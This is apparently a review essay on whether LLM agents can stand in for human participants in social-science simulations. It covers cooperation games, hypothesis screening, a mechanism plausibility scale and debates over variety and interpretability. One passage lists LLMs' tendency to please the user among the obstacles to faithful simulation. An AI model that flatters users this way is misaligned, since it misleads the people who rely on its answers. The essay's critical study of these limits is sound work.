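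The same caution applies to the other new result, which comes from a separate game where agents could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party selfishly. When later partners would learn of the punishment, 64.8% of agents punished, compared with 48.9% when it stayed private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and take the remaining punishment as a sign of intrinsic moral motives. These are estimates for the agents, and an agent might also punish in private because its persona describes its character as fair.

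Cross and colleagues had not tested either prediction on people, and they named this as the most immediate next step. The prediction about discussion was also fairly likely to be right, because economists had run public goods games with communication for decades and generally found that it raises contributions. GPT-4o may have learned this from their papers. A more informative human experiment would test whether talking still helps when players can already gossip and exclude one another.

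The simulation could help to plan that experiment if the planners allow for its effect being too large. The simulated difference is about 0.43 standard deviations, which requires about 86 participants per condition by the rule of thumb 16/d². But Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects were two to three times as large as human ones. If the same is true here, the experiment needs between about 340 and 770 participants per condition. Players who share groups also influence each other, which would raise these numbers.

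### A similar prediction compared with people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a related simulation with human players. Their paper, *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, presents a system in which LLMs design a social experiment, run it with LLM agents and write a report. The researchers used the system to study how a leader's contribution to a public goods game affects the players who follow.

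The system designed an experiment with six conditions. The leader gave 2, 5 or 8 of 10 tokens, and either chose the amount or had it assigned. Followers saw the amount and whether the leader had chosen it before deciding how much to give. The agents gave more when the leader gave more, and slightly more when the leader's amount had been assigned. Wang and colleagues ran the same experiment with 120 people, who showed both effects. Across the six conditions, the average contributions of people and agents correlated at r = 0.915.

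Most of that correlation probably comes from the less surprising effect. The leader's amount had a coefficient of 0.491 among people, and the way it was set had one of 0.251. If these are on a common standardized scale and the two effects simply add up, a forecast based on the leader's amount alone would correlate with the human averages at

0.491 / √(0.491² + 0.251²) ≈ 0.89.

So a rule that followers give more when leaders do, with no LLM, would have come close to the same figure.

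The effect of forcing the leader is a better test, because it could plausibly have been positive or negative. The agents got its direction right but its size wrong. Their coefficients were 0.794 for the amount and 0.104 for the way it was set, so they responded too strongly to the amount and too weakly to the leader's freedom to choose. Their contributions also varied less than people's, by a factor of 20 to 300.

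Wang and colleagues suggest that followers blame a leader who freely gives too little, but not one who had no choice. If so, the gap between forced and chosen contributions should be widest when the leader gives 2 tokens and shrink as the leader gives more. Among people, it instead widened at 5 and 8 tokens. The human data thus support the predicted direction but count against the explanation. Followers may instead treat an assigned amount as a hint about what the experimenters expect, which a researcher could test by telling them that a computer drew the amount at random.

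### How well a simulation screens ideas

A simulation that suggests experiments saves effort only if it filters out bad ideas more often than good ones. Suppose a platform has 40 ideas for reducing herding, of which 10 would work. In Cui and colleagues' replications, GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 76% of the cases where people had shown one and in 72% of the cases where they had not. A filter with these rates would pass about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 22 of the 30 bad ones. Good ideas would make up about 26% of those that passed, compared with 25% of the original list.

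Ranking the ideas by GPT-4's predicted effect sizes should work better, since its forecasts in Hewitt and colleagues' collection correlated strongly with real effects. But a platform's staff could rank them too. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, point out that laypeople scored 84% on this correlation, adjusted for measurement error, against 91% for GPT-4. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict, where a forecast would be most useful.

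A similar question about what the simulation adds comes up when researchers use one to screen explanations. Wang and colleagues had their system compare three explanations of which pupils get a teacher's attention. Each explanation became a rule in a simulation of 221 classrooms, with pupils' profiles taken from a Chinese education survey.

| What attracts attention | Correlation between simulated and surveyed attention | Variation in surveyed attention that a regression explains |
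|---|---|---|
| Communicative ability | 0.152 | 12.1% |
| Academic achievement | 0.122 | 0.6% |
| Family status | 0.113 | 0.4% |

The simulation and a regression on the survey data, which the researchers already had, both favour communicative ability, but the regression separates the three accounts clearly and the simulation hardly does. Unlike the regression, the simulation describes a process, in which expressive pupils gather more attention round by round. But this process was too rigid. Only 1.8% of simulated pupils moved from low to high attention, compared with 16.6% in the survey.

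Simulations can also help researchers test an experiment's materials. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes running simulated participants through a design to improve it before people take part. If agents misread a question, people may too, and the researcher can check the wording without assuming that agents think like people.

A simulation can help people recall what they know even when it is plainly wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe how Yuxuan Li, Sauvik Das and Hirokazu Shirado spent a year developing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted the predictions, but mistakes in the simulated evacuations reminded them of concerns they had not listed, such as wheelchair ramps.

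"It generates hypotheses" could become an excuse for any simulation. Zhao and colleagues cite Eckhart Arnold's complaint that modellers of cooperation call their models exploratory when critics press them, without saying where the exploration ends. Researchers have published over 16,000 articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma since 1960, but Northcott and Alexandrova judge that it has largely failed to explain real social phenomena. A fair test of LLM simulations as a source of hypotheses would count how many of their hypotheses researchers tested on people, and compare the success rate with that of hypotheses from experts.

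### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Modellers using Zhao and colleagues' scale must state what their simulation is meant to support. Its four levels add, in turn, the simulation itself, a defined target, a hypothesis about the mechanism, and evidence. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary simulation of a social media platform.

At Level 0, researchers let LLM agents post, reply and share, and watch what happens. They have no particular effect in mind, so no result could prove them wrong. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, is also at this level.

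At Level 1, the researchers define a target. For example, they might count the platform as polarized if the sentiment of posts separates into clusters over time. If measurements of the output show these clusters, the simulation has generative sufficiency, even if its prompt told agents to disagree. The researchers might also forecast polarization on similar platforms. But the clusters could come from the prompts, the network or the feed algorithm, and measurements of the output don't distinguish these causes.

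At Level 2, the researchers say how the effect might arise and what each part of the simulation stands for. For example, they propose that users engage with posts that match their views, and that the feed amplifies this by promoting posts with high engagement. Agents stand for users, and the simulated feed stands for the real one. The researchers can now test this hypothesis. If polarization stays the same when they turn off the promotion of popular posts, that promotion is not amplifying it in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues place Schelling's model at this level because its thresholds do not come from data about real households.

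At Level 3, the researchers bring in evidence. They take the agents' starting opinions from a regional survey, copy a real platform's documented ranking function, and show that weaker amplification reduces polarization, in line with earlier findings about people. A model of the ancient settlement of Long House Valley in Arizona is at this level because its harvests and food needs are based on tree rings, soil analysis and studies of Puebloan households.

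The level beyond these, Level Ω, is a simulation known to contain every mechanism behind the effect. Zhao and colleagues consider it unreachable. One reason is that every test of a hypothesis also relies on other assumptions, any of which could be why the test fails. Another is that establishing a mechanism at one level of detail raises new questions at the next.

Level 3 can be easier for LLM simulations to reach than it sounds. In the example, the survey sets where agents start and the ranking function sets what they see, but neither tests how agents change their minds after reading a post, which the LLM supplies. Evidence on that step would look more like Pohl and colleagues' experiment, which recorded people's opinions before and after they read the same comments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence is easy to add and that Level 3 should distinguish better between kinds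 of evidence.

The scale is also hard to apply. When two reviewers independently rated 15 papers, their agreement was 0.207, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the papers received Level 3 from one reviewer and Level 0 from the other. After the team clarified the rules and asked for separate ratings of agents and groups, agreement rose to 0.503 for agents but only 0.255 for groups. Zhao and colleagues then recast the scale as a checklist. The checklist may be most useful to modellers themselves, who have to write down a hypothesis before anyone can test it.

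### Three positions on the method

Anthis and colleagues, the most optimistic, argue that LLM simulations can already be used for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and might later replace some human studies. They cite Hewitt and colleagues' forecasts, Centaur, and Park and colleagues' agents, which were built from interviews with 1,052 Americans. Park's agents predicted each person's survey answers 85% as well as that person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, the agent matches about 68%.

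Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles to simulating people with LLMs: too little variety, biased portrayals of groups, a tendency to please the user, poor performance in new situations, and alienness, their term for producing human-looking results by non-human means. For example, some small language models do clock arithmetic with trigonometric identities, a method as foreign to most people as Craver's sticks. Anthis and colleagues hope that interpretability research will expose such mechanisms, and that AI systems and human minds will converge because both have to model the same world efficiently. The argument for convergence is close to the contravariance argument and has the same weakness.

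Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, accept LLM simulation for the narrower purpose of finding patterns in groups, and want researchers to limit their claims when agents vary less than people. A simulation with the right average but too little variation might support a claim about the price a market tends towards, but not about how many traders bid far above it. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may support no claims about people.

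Of the 21 studies in one review, 14 compared agents with some human benchmark. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variety, and most of those nine found less variety among agents than among people. Of the nine studies in the review whose questions depended most on differences between individuals, four checked both averages and variety.

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which they say rewards mainstream expressions and produces an "average persona". That cannot be the whole cause. If 70% of writers answer yes and 30% no, a model scores best in training by giving yes a probability of 0.7, which preserves the variety. Later tuning, a prompt that leaves out what distinguishes people, and settings that favour the most likely answer can each remove that variety. Researchers can change all three, so Wu and colleagues' boundary may move as methods improve.

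Identity prompts show how hard it is to restore variety to LLMs' answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an experiment in which Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared LLMs playing members of 16 identity groups with 3,200 people. They measured whether the LLMs answered more like group members or like outsiders imagining them, and whether differences within a group disappeared. They concluded that LLMs can misportray groups and erase the differences within them. Outsiders write a good deal of the text about a group, so a persona prompt may produce a stereotype.

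Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object even to an LLM agent without these faults. They think that a model explains by leaving things out, and that LLM agents put too much in. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads:

f(t) = [p + q × F(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of people who have adopted the product by time t, f(t) is the share who adopt at that time, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% adopt in the first year, and 4.25% adopt in a year that starts with half the population already using the product. Doubling q raises the second figure to 8% but leaves the first unchanged, because the first year starts with no adopters to influence anyone.

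Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 LLM agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. A step in the Bass model often represents a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so one chat has to stand for a year of contact. The agents may chat about the weather, so the researcher has to steer them towards the product. If the prompt tells Stony to adopt once enough friends have and the price is low, the conversations are redundant and the model is rule-based again. If it doesn't, nobody can say why Stony adopted. Stony must also stay cautious yet change over decades, and the reasons for the final adoption curve are hard to find in thousands of pages of dialogue. The simulation is too detailed to be a simplification, and it is also too artificial to be a record of how people behave.

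This is a thought experiment, and some of its dilemmas have partial solutions. Flint and colleagues made an opaque agent readable with a table of probabilities, and RePair adds a stated rule to otherwise identical agents. But both methods work best when the agents have few options, which means giving up much of the conversation that made LLMs attractive.

An LLM agent is opaque, so a researcher who uses one to study people has to find out both how it works and whether people work the same way. A defender can also reply that people are just as opaque and that psychologists still learn about them by experiment, but those experiments directly study what the psychologist wants to explain.

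Zeng and colleagues would keep LLM agents for cases such as role play, where the wording of an exchange matters more than its effect on a population. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, would keep them in population models, but only with an explicit environment. They argue that feeds, prices, voting rules and enforcement often shape an outcome more than conversation does. If a platform wants to know what happens when it stops recommending a post, a simulation in which agents only exchange messages can represent the change only as an instruction in the prompt. With a simulated feed, the researcher can make the change in the program without changing the agents' prompts.
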